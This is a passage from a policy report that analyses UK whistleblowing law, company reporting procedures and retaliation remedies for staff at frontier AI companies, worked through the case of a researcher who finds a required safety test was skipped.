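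Her MP is the safest person to tell next. If the missing test counts as a danger to public health, the law treats telling an MP like telling a regulator, so she does not have to show that it was reasonable to choose the MP. If her concern were the theft of model weights, which nobody on the list covers, the law would treat the MP like any other outsider, though a tribunal would probably still be more sympathetic than if she had gone straight to a newspaper.

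She could also offer evidence to a select committee. Parliamentary privilege generally prevents anyone from suing a witness over her evidence, and the Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892 makes it a crime to punish her for giving it, unless she gave it in bad faith. This protection applies whether or not a missing test fits the 1996 Act's list. But the committee has to accept her evidence first, so an email to its chair may not be protected.

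She already meets most of the conditions in section 43G for telling a journalist, because the logs support what she says and she has told her employer. She should refuse any payment from the newspaper and have no plans to sell her story as a book, to avoid a dispute over personal gain. A reward payable under legislation does not count as personal gain under section 43L(2) (*Part IVA Protected disclosures*, 2012).

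Her email to the head of safety is enough even if the company argues that she then chose the wrong regulator. The Act also lets her add what happened after her earlier report, so she can tell the journalist that the head of safety ignored her and the agency closed the case.

Whether it was reasonable to go to the press would now depend partly on how the company and the agency had responded. The company could easily have run the test in three months, which counts strongly in her favour. It is less clear whether the agency's reply helps her. The company could argue that she should have tried another official after learning that this one had no power. She could answer that no regulator is responsible for checking frontier models, and that the law should not require her to write to all 90 prescribed persons while the model stays on sale.

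Her choice of outlet and details would matter too. An experienced journalist can check the story with the company and leave out anything dangerous. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade also treats a social media post as a disclosure to a third party, but nobody checks the post and she cannot take it back. If she went to a journalist and withheld the test questions and customer names, she would have a good case that the disclosure was reasonable, though the tribunal could still decide that a missing test does not tend to show a danger.

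The company might ask the High Court to block the story before it appeared. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge should not normally stop publication before trial unless the company is likely to win. English law recognises a public interest defence to a claim for breach of confidence. In Lion Laboratories v Evans (1984), two former employees gave newspapers internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breathalyser the police were using. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because drivers might be wrongly convicted, even though the manufacturer had not committed any misconduct. A document showing that a company had not tested a dangerous model is fairly similar. But the defence protects her only from the claim for breach of confidence and does not get her job back.

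### Exceptionally serious failures

The Act has a separate route for "exceptionally serious" failures, which requires neither an earlier report nor a fear of retaliation. This route matters mostly in an emergency. Suppose an engineer discovers on a Friday night that a model due for release on Saturday gives expert help with a nerve agent. She trusts her employer, so she cannot claim to fear retaliation, but nobody with authority is answering the phone. She could tell a journalist under this route, although a tribunal would surely ask why she had not tried AISI or the police.

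According to guidance from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the legislation does not define "exceptionally serious", so tribunals decide case by case. It seems wrong that a reasonable belief is not enough in an emergency, when people have to act on incomplete evidence. Parliament could adopt the EU Directive's test of reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger. It could also keep the requirement that the choice of recipient be reasonable, which would still deny protection to someone who posted the model's answers online.

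### Classified work

Some frontier AI staff work with government on defence or intelligence. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for officials and government contractors to make certain damaging disclosures without authority. It covers security and intelligence, defence, international relations, and information that would help people commit crimes. The Act's definition of "government contractor" includes the contractor's employees, so it would cover a researcher employed by a private company that is paid to test a model for the Ministry of Defence. It is less clear whether a company becomes a contractor just by voluntarily letting AISI test its model.

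Intelligence officers face a stricter rule, which applies to any unauthorised disclosure about their work, even one that does no damage. Ministers can extend this rule to other people by written notice, and might do so for AI specialists who work closely with the intelligence services.

A worker who broke these rules could go to prison and would have no claim under the 1996 Act if the company dismissed her. The House of Lords confirmed that the 1989 Act has no public interest defence in R v Shayler (2002), the case of a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper. The judges thought the restriction acceptable partly because he could have raised his concerns with certain officials or asked for permission to publish.

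Suppose a researcher with security clearance finds that a model her company tested for the Ministry of Defence can leak military information to ordinary users, and that her manager has reported that the test found no problems. She may lawfully raise this inside the company or with the ministry in the course of her work. If both ignore her, she cannot safely take the details to her MP, because MPs have no general authority to receive official secrets. The law therefore gives her the fewest options where mistakes could be most dangerous.

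### The Stewart case

Josie Stewart, a senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, had worked on the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. She gave the BBC programme Newsnight information about how badly the government had handled it, and about the role of the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in evacuating the staff of an animal charity. A BBC journalist accidentally exposed her identity by posting an image that showed her email address. She was not prosecuted, but the Foreign Office withdrew her security clearance and then dismissed her.

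In February 2025 an employment tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unfair because her disclosure was protected. It found that going to the BBC was reasonable because another whistleblower had already made similar allegations public and ministers were disputing them. The ruling is encouraging for the London researcher because it shows that even a senior official with duties of confidentiality can meet the test for telling the press. However, other tribunals do not have to follow it, and it depended heavily on ministers' public denials, so a researcher who reveals a problem that nobody has heard of would find it harder to rely on.

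Protect's *Public Office Accountability Report Stage Briefing* (2026) uses the case to argue that civil servants need an independent place to take their concerns. The Civil Service Commission can consider only breaches of the civil service code, and often refers cases back to the department. In Protect's view, an official who cannot speak candidly inside her department must choose between the media and silence. AISI's staff are civil servants, so this affects them directly. If senior officials hid a bad test result to keep a company's cooperation, the testers who knew about it would have the same problem as Stewart.

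In its 2020 report on official data, the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended creating an independent statutory commissioner to receive and investigate concerns that a person could not lawfully make public. It also recommended a public interest defence for people who do go public. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older spying laws but included neither recommendation.

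The commissioner is easier to justify than a public interest defence, because the secret stays with people cleared to hear it. The defence could protect somebody whose disclosure had already done serious harm, and a jury would have to judge that harm from evidence the government might not want to reveal. But the argument for the defence is much stronger if there is no commissioner, since a person with a grave concern may have nowhere else to go. A commissioner dealing with AI would need to borrow technical experts, preferably from outside AISI when the complaint is about AISI.

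### What companies may fairly keep secret

Frontier companies have good reasons for confidentiality besides the risk that rivals or criminals will copy or misuse their models. They also hold customers' private data and know of security flaws they have not yet fixed.

Confidentiality can also make people more candid in safety work. If testers expect every draft to reach the press, they may write less down, and managers may let fewer people see the results. Fewer employees would then know enough to blow the whistle, and investigators would have worse records.

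These arguments support keeping technical details confidential, but they don't justify hiding the fact that a company skipped a test it had promised, still less a lifelong ban on criticism. A company can already sue over false statements that damage it. There is a stronger case for confidentiality in some negotiated settlements, because both sides may want to end a dispute quietly and, as Mondaq notes, employees can benefit from confidentiality too. A term that a worker chose with legal advice is easier to defend than one a company gives to everyone who leaves.

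### Comparing the reforms

The simplest change would be to require every confidentiality agreement to state, in plain English, that the worker may report serious risks to named bodies such as AISI, regulators and her MP. A sentence allowing "protected disclosures under Part IVA" would help very few people, since few people other than lawyers would know what it means. The United States already has similar rules. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act 2016, an employer that leaves out a notice about whistleblowers' rights cannot claim certain damages and legal fees from the employee. California requires exit agreements with non-disparagement clauses to tell workers that they may still discuss unlawful conduct at work. Even clear wording would not remove a worker's fear of losing her shares.

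A ban on forfeiting shares should stop a company from cancelling vested shares, buying them back cheaply or blocking their sale because somebody made a protected disclosure or refused to sign a non-disparagement clause. It would have to bind every company in the group, because otherwise an American parent could still do these things to employees of its British subsidiary. The company should still be able to recover shares from somebody who sold its model weights to a rival. New discretionary awards are harder to protect because no worker has a right to one, so a worker who was denied one would have to rely on a retaliation claim. S. 1792, the US Senate bill, would stop contracts from waiving its protections but does not set out detailed rules of this kind for shares.

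Penalties would discourage companies from writing unlawful clauses. If a British company includes a term that section 43J cancels, normally the worst outcome for the company is that it cannot enforce the term, and some staff will still believe the term is binding. The SEC's rule works better because the agency can act before anyone has lost a job. In 2023 it fined D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, $10 million over agreements that could have discouraged employees from reporting to the agency. The UK government already suggests civil penalties for employers that fail to set up proper whistleblowing procedures, and the same enforcement body could check exit agreements. It would need to penalise only clauses that clearly go too far, because employers are also uncertain about the boundaries of a protected disclosure.

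None of these changes would help someone whose evidence is classified or too dangerous to email. They need a secure route to a person with the right clearance. The government could probably create part of this route without legislation by formally authorising contractors to take concerns about AI to a small vetted team at AISI, because the Official Secrets Act allows authorised disclosures. An independent commissioner would be better, particularly for complaints about the government's own conduct, but would need an Act of Parliament.

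For most people at frontier companies, the ban on forfeiture combined with penalties would probably make the most difference, because it would remove the largest financial threat and give companies a reason to stop making it. Mandatory wording is easy enough to add at the same time. The secure route would help far fewer people, but some of them may know about the most serious dangers, and they are the only group who can be imprisoned under present law for telling an MP.

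## What companies should have to do with a report

The London researcher first told her head of safety about the missing test, as most workers would. She got no reply, and British law did not entitle her to one. The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, published in April 2026, recommends that employers have a policy, act on disclosures and keep a worker's identity confidential if the worker asks, but none of this is compulsory. The guidance also suggests telling workers how long the process will take, what feedback they may get and that they don't need to bring evidence.

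An employer that ignores this advice takes a small risk. Howard Kennedy notes that a tribunal hearing a whistleblowing claim might view the lack of a procedure unfavourably. But that matters only if the employer retaliates and the worker sues. Stricter rules apply in a few regulated sectors, including banking.

### Guidance or a legal duty

The 2026 consultation offers a choice between more detailed guidance, which employers could still ignore, and a legal duty on all public sector employers and on private employers (including charities) with at least 50 employees. The duty would require these employers to have "appropriate and effective" procedures, explain them to workers in a written policy and follow up on disclosures.

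To follow up on a report, an employer would have to take reasonable and proportionate steps to assess whether the disclosure has merit, then decide what, if anything, to do about it, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain. This is less than a formal investigation. In the researcher's case, somebody might spend an afternoon looking for the test results. If they turned up on a server in California, the company could tell her and close the matter. Even if they didn't turn up, the company could decide to keep selling the model.

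An employer that broke the duty would face civil penalties, possibly from a government body that ministers have yet to choose. Legal 500 expects notes of who looked at a disclosure, what they decided and when the worker heard back to become evidence of compliance. An inspector could check those notes without knowing anything about biological weapons, so the duty could work even though Britain has no AI regulator. But a company could keep perfect notes while dismissing every concern it received.

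Stephenson Harwood report that a statutory duty could raise compliance costs and give employers less flexibility. This may be a fair complaint from a firm with 60 employees, but the cost would be negligible for a frontier company. The duty is a better option than improved guidance. Guidance would help employers who want to handle reports well and don't know how, but it would do little about a manager who knows that the company skipped a test and hopes nobody will ask.

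Protect (2025) goes further and proposes that every employer be required to investigate whistleblowing concerns. According to Protect, public officials in Australia must already investigate all concerns except frivolous or vexatious ones. Fully investigating every complaint would waste time, but for a serious danger, "reasonable and proportionate steps" should mean more than asking the head of safety whether the test took place and accepting the answer.

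### One report under Irish and FCA rules

The government could model the duty on Irish law or on the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Suppose the researcher sends her report on 1 March.

Under section 6A of Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, which applies the EU Directive's deadlines, the company would have to acknowledge the researcher's report in writing by 8 March. An impartial person would have to handle it, which should rule out the head of safety. That person would first assess whether there was any evidence of wrongdoing. If there was none, they could close the case and give the researcher their reasons. If there was, the company would have to take appropriate action. It would have to give her feedback by 8 June, and she could ask for more every three months until the case ended. The company would have to protect her identity, but if she reported anonymously,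 it would not normally have to accept the report.

The FCA's rules, written for banks, insurers and similar firms, set no deadlines. Under them, the company would have to assess the report properly, pass it to the right people and give feedback where feasible and appropriate. The researcher might hear back in a week, or never if the company thought feedback inappropriate. These rules are stronger in other ways. A firm must accept anonymous reports and make a non-executive director its "whistleblowers' champion", responsible for keeping the system independent. Its board must also receive a report on the system at least once a year.

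The FCA can also punish executives. In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior banker he had hired. The FCA and the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined him £642,430. Britain has no AI regulator that could fine the head of a frontier AI company for doing the same.

The Irish deadlines would help the researcher more if the company was ignoring her, while the FCA's champion would help more if senior executives had decided to skip the test. The government could combine the two, but it would still need a faster procedure for AI, because a company can release a model long before three months are up.

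### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the fullest such policy that any frontier company has published. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it treats "Misconduct" and "AI Safety Concerns" differently. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Investigators collect documents and interview the people involved. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and may take the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. The policy states that this review is not a formal investigation. OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review ends but sets no deadline.

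If the researcher worked at OpenAI, her report could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. The policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety plan, as a safety concern, but it treats an intentional breach of AI safety policy as misconduct. She might therefore get an investigation and a deadline only if somebody skipped the test on purpose, which she has no way of knowing. She could also argue that skipping the test broke California's SB 53, since the policy counts any breach of AI safety law as misconduct.

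OpenAI's policy lets staff report to an outside authority without telling the company first. It defines an outside authority as a public body that enforces the law or has legal authority to receive reports. AISI is neither, so the promise may not cover a report to it unless ministers make it a prescribed person. The promise also doesn't cover reports to private groups. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

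An appendix adds terms for the EU, Ireland, India, Korea and the United Arab Emirates, including which Irish regulators an employee may contact. It has no terms for the UK and doesn't mention the 1996 Act or its prescribed persons. OpenAI could reasonably say that British law requires no particular procedure, and a statutory duty would remove that excuse.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a narrower policy that Anthropic published in December 2025. The policy covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing severe risks. The October 2024 version of that plan promised an anonymous way to notify the executive in charge of the plan, and a route to the board if the report concerned that executive. An employee who found a danger the plan did not mention would have to rely on procedures that outsiders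 cannot read.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025 and had not explained why, according to *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies. Its staff can use Google's public Code of Conduct, which covers employees and the extended workforce and forbids retaliation. Google also mentions several internal whistleblowing policies in its survey answers, published in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

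The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an overall score of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, with individual items scored up to 10. The top three had similar overall scores but different strengths. OpenAI got 10 for making its policy easy to find but 3 for the range of people it protected, while Google got 2 for the first and 10 for the second. The scores predate Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's latest revision, so both companies might score higher now.

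### The campaign for publication

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for companies to publish these policies. Of the six companies AIWI had looked at, only OpenAI had done so by then. *AI Companies*, the launch announcement, lists what AIWI wanted to see, including who is protected, how the company investigates and how staff can report outside it.

Anthropic's partial policy is the main advance since then. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) still lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published nothing. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given Meta a score of 8 for the accessibility of its policy, so the two groups may disagree about whether a general company document counts.

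When a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, outsiders can point out its faults. AIWI sent OpenAI a critique of its 2024 policy, and judges that the 2026 version wholly or partly adopts 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy, so the critique may not have caused all of these changes. UK law should require frontier companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. These contain few trade secrets, and publishing them would also let researchers compare employers before accepting a job.

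### What an AI company would need to add

Under a general procedure, the researcher's report might go to a compliance officer who cannot judge whether the missing test matters, while the people with the expertise to judge may belong to the team that skipped it. The company should therefore pair an independent case handler with a technical reviewer from another team, or with an outside expert who has agreed to keep the information secure. AIWI finds it unclear whether the experts OpenAI consults come from inside the company.

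The researcher should also be able to take her concern to someone above the executives. OpenAI's compliance team can send a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but AIWI found no way for an employee to do so herself if she disagrees with the outcome. A British rule should give her the right to ask a non-executive director to review the case. That director would have to sit on the parent company's board, because the directors of a London subsidiary may all be employees of the group, with no power over a release that managers in San Francisco have approved.

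Anonymity is harder to provide in a company that closely monitors its own systems, as a frontier company must to protect its model weights. OpenAI says its anonymous reporting line gives it no access to metadata that would reveal who sent a report. This is valuable, but the researcher had to open the test records to discover the gap, and the access logs may show that only four people opened them that month. A company could also use a language model to compare the report with its employees' past messages to try to identify the author.

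A rule against retaliation does not prevent this kind of search. Staley tried to identify an anonymous reporter, and the law should forbid companies from doing the same, except in cases such as a real threat to steal model weights. Someone outside the reporter's management chain should have to approve any search under that exception and record the reason. The case handler could also ask for the test records of several models at once, so that the request does not point to the reporter.

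Neither the Irish nor the FCA rules include a procedure for an urgent danger before a release. Suppose the researcher discovers on Tuesday that nobody has run the test, and the model goes on sale on Friday. The company could acknowledge her report the following Monday and still meet the Irish deadline, but customers would already have been using the model for three days. If a report concerns a serious danger linked to a planned release, the company should have to give her an answer, with reasons, before the release. Somebody who is not responsible for the launch should decide that answer, and a record of the decision should go to the board.

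Complaints should not delay a product for long, though companies might object that any employee could then cause a delay by filing one. A reviewer could reject a weak complaint in an hour, and checking whether a test took place should not take much longer. If nobody ran the test, current law would still let the company release the model, but at least one senior person would have had to put their name to that decision.

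### The 50-employee threshold

Headcount is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. The AI company Safe Superintelligence reportedly had about 20 employees in 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. A British company of that size could train a very powerful model and have no duty to follow up on a report about it.

The threshold could also miss the UK offices of much larger companies. If the law counted only the staff of each British employer, a company with thousands of employees in California and 40 in London would have no duty to the 40. A company could also avoid the duty by splitting 120 British staff evenly across three subsidiaries. OpenAI's policy applies its extra EU terms only in member states where it has at least 50 employees, so how Parliament counts staff could affect what workers receive.

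Parliament should keep the threshold for ordinary businesses but apply the duty to every employer in a group that trains frontier models, whatever the employer's size. It could define those groups by computing power, as SB 53 does. The duty would not apply to a start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model. It should also require AI companies to accept reports from outside testers and suppliers' staff, who may work for firms with only five or six people.

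### Correction or exposure

Nobody has published good data on how often internal reports at AI companies lead to a correction. OpenAI's policy does not require it to publish figures on reports and their outcomes. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' policies, but AIWI is an advocacy group, and the employees it hears from may not be typical.

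Evidence from other industries is discouraging but hard to interpret. Protect found that 40% of callers to its advice line in 2024 said their employer had ignored them, and it says more than two thirds of its callers describe serious retaliation. These figures probably make internal reporting look worse than it is, because people whose manager thanks them and fixes the problem have little reason to call a legal advice line. But the figures do show that many people get no useful response.

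AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research that found internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This is weak evidence, because if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would bring about nine in ten of the cases even if reporting externally were just as risky. About three quarters of the people who have won whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had first raised the problem inside their company.

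Some evidence favours internal channels. Two American accounting professors, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, studied records from more than a thousand companies and found that those with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. The channels may not explain the whole difference, because well-run companies might both attract more reports and break fewer laws. But the finding suggests that it is a good sign when a reporting line receives many reports.

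The civil service shows the risk of relying on written procedures. *Good government relies on good whistleblowing* (Pepper-Parsons, 2024) notes that only 52% of civil servants thought it safe to challenge the way things were done, and that departments did not collect the data to show whether their policies worked. Frontier companies should have to tell a regulator how many reports they receive, how long they take to respond and what they change as a result. Published figures would have to be less detailed, because detailed figures could identify someone in a small team.

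Staff do sometimes influence executives without a formal channel. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that, after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, AI workers met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged top executives to pause development. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But one employee who knows about one missing test has much less influence over a chief executive than hundreds of employees anxious about the company's direction, so she needs somebody whose job is to answer her.

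David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in the autumn, argues that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture, in a resignation statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He is right that a company determined to ignore a report can do so within almost any procedure. But a duty to give reasons would make this harder to hide, and the researcher could show those reasons, or the lack of them, to a regulator. She should never have to report internally first, because some companies would spend the time trying to identify her instead of looking for the test results.

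## Retaliation, proof and remedies

If the company identifies the researcher, it may move her to other work or dismiss her. The 1996 Act gives her a different claim for each, and the claim for dismissal, the worse punishment, is harder to prove. In both claims the tribunal has to decide why the company acted, and the company holds most of the documents that would show its reasons.

### Detriment and dismissal

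| | Detriment (section 47B) | Automatically unfair dismissal (section 103A) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Any worker | Employees only |
| Part the disclosure must have played | More than a trivial influence | The only or main reason |
| Who must prove the reason | The employer, once the worker has shown a protected disclosure and harm | The employer, if the employee has enough service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal; otherwise the employee |
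| Whom the claim is against | The employer and the colleagues responsible | The employer |
| Compensation for injury to feelings | Yes | No |
| Interim relief | No | Yes |

The standard for detriment claims comes from Fecitt v NHS Manchester (2011), in which the Court of Appeal asked whether the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on the employer. If the researcher's manager acted mainly because she had missed two deadlines, but was also annoyed by her email about the test, she should win if he took her off the project. She would lose the whistleblowing claim if he dismissed her, because the email was not his main reason.

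Employers can still defeat the easier claim by showing that they acted for a reason other than the disclosure. In Fecitt, three nurses reported that a colleague was exaggerating his qualifications. He admitted it, but the report divided staff at their walk-in centre, and managers moved nurses who had complained. The court accepted that the managers did this to end the conflict, not to punish the disclosure. An AI company could make the same argument if it moved a researcher whose teammates no longer wanted to work with her after she reported a concern.

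The rules on proof help whistleblowers. Once a whistleblower has shown a protected disclosure and a detriment, section 48(2) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 requires the employer to show why it acted. In a dismissal claim, she has to prove the reason herself only if she hasn't worked there long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. The qualifying period is two years, but it will fall to six months on 1 January 2027, according to SE Solicitors' *Longer Delays for Employment Tribunal Claims*. The change should help recent recruits at fast-growing AI companies.

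However, a tribunal that rejects the employer's explanation for a dismissal does not have to accept the employee's. The Court of Appeal held in Kuzel v Roche Products (2008) that the tribunal may find that the real reason was one neither side had suggested. If the company blamed a reorganisation that never happened, the researcher would have a strong case, but she could still lose if the tribunal thought her manager had dismissed her out of personal dislike.

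A whistleblower cannot count on a regulator to help her prove that her employer retaliated against her for raising a concern. One prescribed person told Grant Thornton that it declines requests to attend hearings and can only confirm that the claimant raised a concern.

### Hidden motives

In a large company, the person who signs the dismissal letter may know little about the whistleblower's report. Royal Mail v Jhuti (2019) concerned an employee who told her manager that a colleague seemed to be breaking the rules on customer incentives. He pressed her to withdraw the allegation, then created a false picture of her as a poor performer. A second manager, who never met her, believed it and dismissed her in good faith.

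The Supreme Court held that the dismissal was still for whistleblowing. If somebody above the employee in the hierarchy wants her dismissed because of a disclosure and invents another reason to hide this, a tribunal can treat the hidden reason as the company's own. The London researcher could therefore win even if an honest executive in San Francisco dismissed her based on a misleading appraisal from the head of safety.

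Jhuti would help her less if the misleading appraisal came from a teammate of the same rank. It also applies only to dismissal, and in William v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust (2024) the Employment Appeal Tribunal refused to extend it to detriment claims. If the executive had moved her to another team in good faith instead of dismissing her, she would probably have to bring her claim over the appraisal rather than the move.

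### Dismissal for the manner of a report

Employers often say they objected to how an employee raised a concern, not to the concern itself. In Kong v Gulf International Bank (2022), an auditor warned that a legal agreement did not protect the bank properly, and she criticised the head of legal's professional awareness. The head of legal said she could no longer work with the auditor, and the bank dismissed the auditor. The Court of Appeal accepted that the managers had acted because of the personal criticism and that this was separable from the warning, so her whistleblowing claim failed.

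This reasoning is risky for safety staff, because it is hard to report that nobody ran a test without implying that a particular colleague failed to do their job. However, the court said that tribunals should look closely at employers who try to separate a disclosure from the employee's conduct in making it. A company would have a weak case if it complained only that the researcher's email was blunt, and a better one if she had sent the whole office a message calling the head of safety a murderer.

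Gathering proof can be just as risky. In Bolton School v Evans (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer network to show that it was insecure. The school disciplined him, and the Court of Appeal held that this was for the break-in, not for his warning. An engineer who finds that hundreds of people can copy a model's weights should therefore not copy them to prove it.

An employee who loses on this point may still win an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, as the auditor in Kong did. For well-paid staff, that has been a poor substitute because the law caps the main award (at £123,543 since April 2026). SE Solicitors report that the cap will end on 1 January 2027. After that, a researcher with six months' service could recover her full losses without proving that whistleblowing was the main reason for her dismissal, if the company had acted unreasonably. But the company could defend itself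 by showing that many reasonable employers would have dismissed her for the same conduct.

### Claims against individual managers

The Court of Appeal held in Timis v Osipov (2018) that a worker's right to claim against a colleague who retaliated also covers the decision to dismiss the worker. An oil company had dismissed its chief executive after he raised concerns about how it was run, and the court upheld an award of about £1.7 million against the company and two of its directors.

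The ruling lets an employee avoid the stricter dismissal test. If she sues the manager who dismissed her, she only needs to show that her disclosure had more than a trivial influence on him. She can then try to hold the company responsible for what he did. The Employment Appeal Tribunal gave conflicting answers on whether the Act allows this last step. In Rice v Wicked Vision (2025), the Court of Appeal held that it does, mainly because Osipov bound the court, though the judges doubted that Osipov was right. The Supreme Court may still have to decide the question.

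For now, an employee's lawyer will usually want to bring both claims. Personal liability may also deter managers who would not worry about losing the company's money. Employers can fairly object that it exposes middle managers who carry out their superiors' decisions. Personal liability deters less if the company promises to pay whatever its managers owe.

### From dismissal to judgment

Suppose the company dismisses the researcher on 1 February 2027. She would have until 8 February to apply for interim relief, or until 15 February under the government's proposal.

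At an interim relief hearing, a judge quickly assesses, usually from documents, whether an employee is likely to prove that the company dismissed her for whistleblowing. In Taplin v Shippam (1978), the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean a "pretty good chance" of success, and later cases have made clear that this means more than a 51% chance. If the employee succeeds at this hearing and the company will not take her back, the judge can order it to keep paying her until the case ends, and she keeps the money even if she later loses the case.

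She would have to find a lawyer, understand the test and collect her evidence within a week of losing her job, probably after the company had cut off her email. A participant in one of Grant Thornton's focus groups said the limit was too short. Another said that employers' appeals had delayed payments that were supposed to be urgent.

She has longer to bring her main claim. The traditional limit is three months less one day, which would end on 30 April. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for an increase to six months, which would give her until 31 July. Real Employment Law Advice's *How long will it take to reach a final hearing* (July 2026) gives 1 October 2026 as the start date, but Peninsula's *Extended whistleblowing protection under Employment Rights Act 2025* mentions draft regulations that extend the limit only for "certain" claims from that date. A late claim usually fails however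 strong it is, so she should work to 30 April unless a lawyer confirms a later deadline.

The extra three months would help. One whistleblower told Grant Thornton that the short time limit had forced them to sue before an internal grievance was finished, which put the employer on the defensive. But an employee who needs interim relief would still have to sue within a week or two, before any grievance could settle the dispute.

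Unless she is applying for interim relief, she must contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before starting a claim. Acas tries to arrange a settlement, and the time limit normally stops running while it does so. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that advises employers, reports that this stage is taking up to three months. Acas reports that 68% of the notifications it received between October and December 2025, covering all kinds of employment dispute, did not lead to a tribunal claim. Some of the people involved settled, but others may have given up.

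ARAG's *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* puts the average time from claim to closure at 59.6 weeks in April 2026, almost three months longer than a year earlier. If the researcher filed her claim on 8 February 2027 and it took 59.6 weeks, it would close around the end of March 2028.

Her claim would probably take longer than average, because the average includes claims that settle or collapse early. Higgs LLP's *Employment Tribunal backlog continues to increase* explains that whistleblowing cases need more evidence and longer hearings, which are harder to schedule. The wait also depends on where she worked. Mondaq expects a five-day hearing in London South to take place in 2029, and Blake Morgan's *Increasing concern about employment tribunal backlog* mentions reports of hearings in London and the south-east listed for 2030.

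The employment tribunal backlog is still growing. Between April and June 2026, tribunals received 14,000 single claims and closed 6,100, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). At the end of June, 70,000 were open, 51% more than a year earlier. Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* blames underinvestment, noting that tribunals used to handle far more cases than they do now.

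Delay harms both sides. DAC Beachcroft warn employers that their witnesses may no longer be available. By 2029 the company will have replaced the untested model several times, and the people who decided to release it may work for its competitors. But somebody without a salary often can't afford to wait as long as the company can.

### Settlement

Most whistleblowing claims end without a judgment. Whistleblowers told Grant Thornton that some employers wait to offer a settlement until just before the final hearing, when it is too late for the tribunal to reassign the hearing slot. One accepted an offer after realising that tribunal judgments can be searched online, because they did not want future employers to find out that they had blown the whistle.

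A worker who settles and keeps her job has to be careful about what she gives up. Thompsons' *Settling protected disclosures* (2024) describes Ajaz v Homerton University Hospital, in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal considered later claims by a worker who had settled through Acas. Those claims had to concern events after the settlement and could not rely on integral parts of the old complaint. If the researcher settles over her removal from the project, she may find it harder to complain next year that the company is still keeping her off it.

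### What the tribunal figures show

Grant Thornton analysed the official statistics on closed whistleblowing claims from April 2014 to March 2021. It classed an average of 38% of the outcomes as favourable to the employee, though this does not mean that 38% of whistleblowers won their cases. The figure for all employment claims was 42%.

The barrister Joseph England (2023), in *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’*, gives a full breakdown for the last of those years, covering 1,961 claims:

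| Outcome, 2020–21 | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Settled through Acas | 33% |
| Withdrawn, including private settlements | 28% |
| Dismissed after withdrawal | 11% |
| Lost at a hearing | 10% |
| Struck out | 10% |
| Won at a hearing | 3% |
| Dismissed at a preliminary hearing | 2% |
| Default judgment for the claimant | 1% |
| Other | 2% |

Wins, default judgments and Acas settlements add up to 37%, so the review probably counted every Acas settlement as a good result for the employee. Some will have been, but a company may also pay a small sum to end a weak claim, since it can rarely recover its legal costs, and some workers settle strong claims for little because they have run out of money. On the other hand, the review's figure may leave out private settlements recorded as withdrawals.

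Claimants won roughly a quarter of the whistleblowing claims decided at a full hearing. Only 13% of all claims reached that stage, so the 3% success rate that campaigners often quote, which is a share of all claims, is misleading. Grant Thornton found published success rates between 3% and 21%, and much of that difference may depend on whether the rates include claims that never reached a hearing.

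The underlying data are weak too. The statistics classify claims by the boxes claimants tick on the claim form, and there are no usable figures on outcomes after March 2021. Grant Thornton tried to fill the gap by having an AI model extract the results and reasons from 6,784 tribunal documents. Researchers checked a sample of 25 cases by hand, found too many errors, and abandoned the exercise.

More recent figures show a rise in claims but don't include their outcomes. Linklaters' *Employment tribunal claims* reports that whistleblowing claims rose from 2,928 one year to 6,842 the next. Some of the rise may come from a change in record-keeping, because *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* counts claims by type only if they are on the newer of two case management systems. An employment lawyer quoted in Halborns' *More whistleblowing claims, zero success* thinks more people are labelling ordinary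 disputes as whistleblowing.

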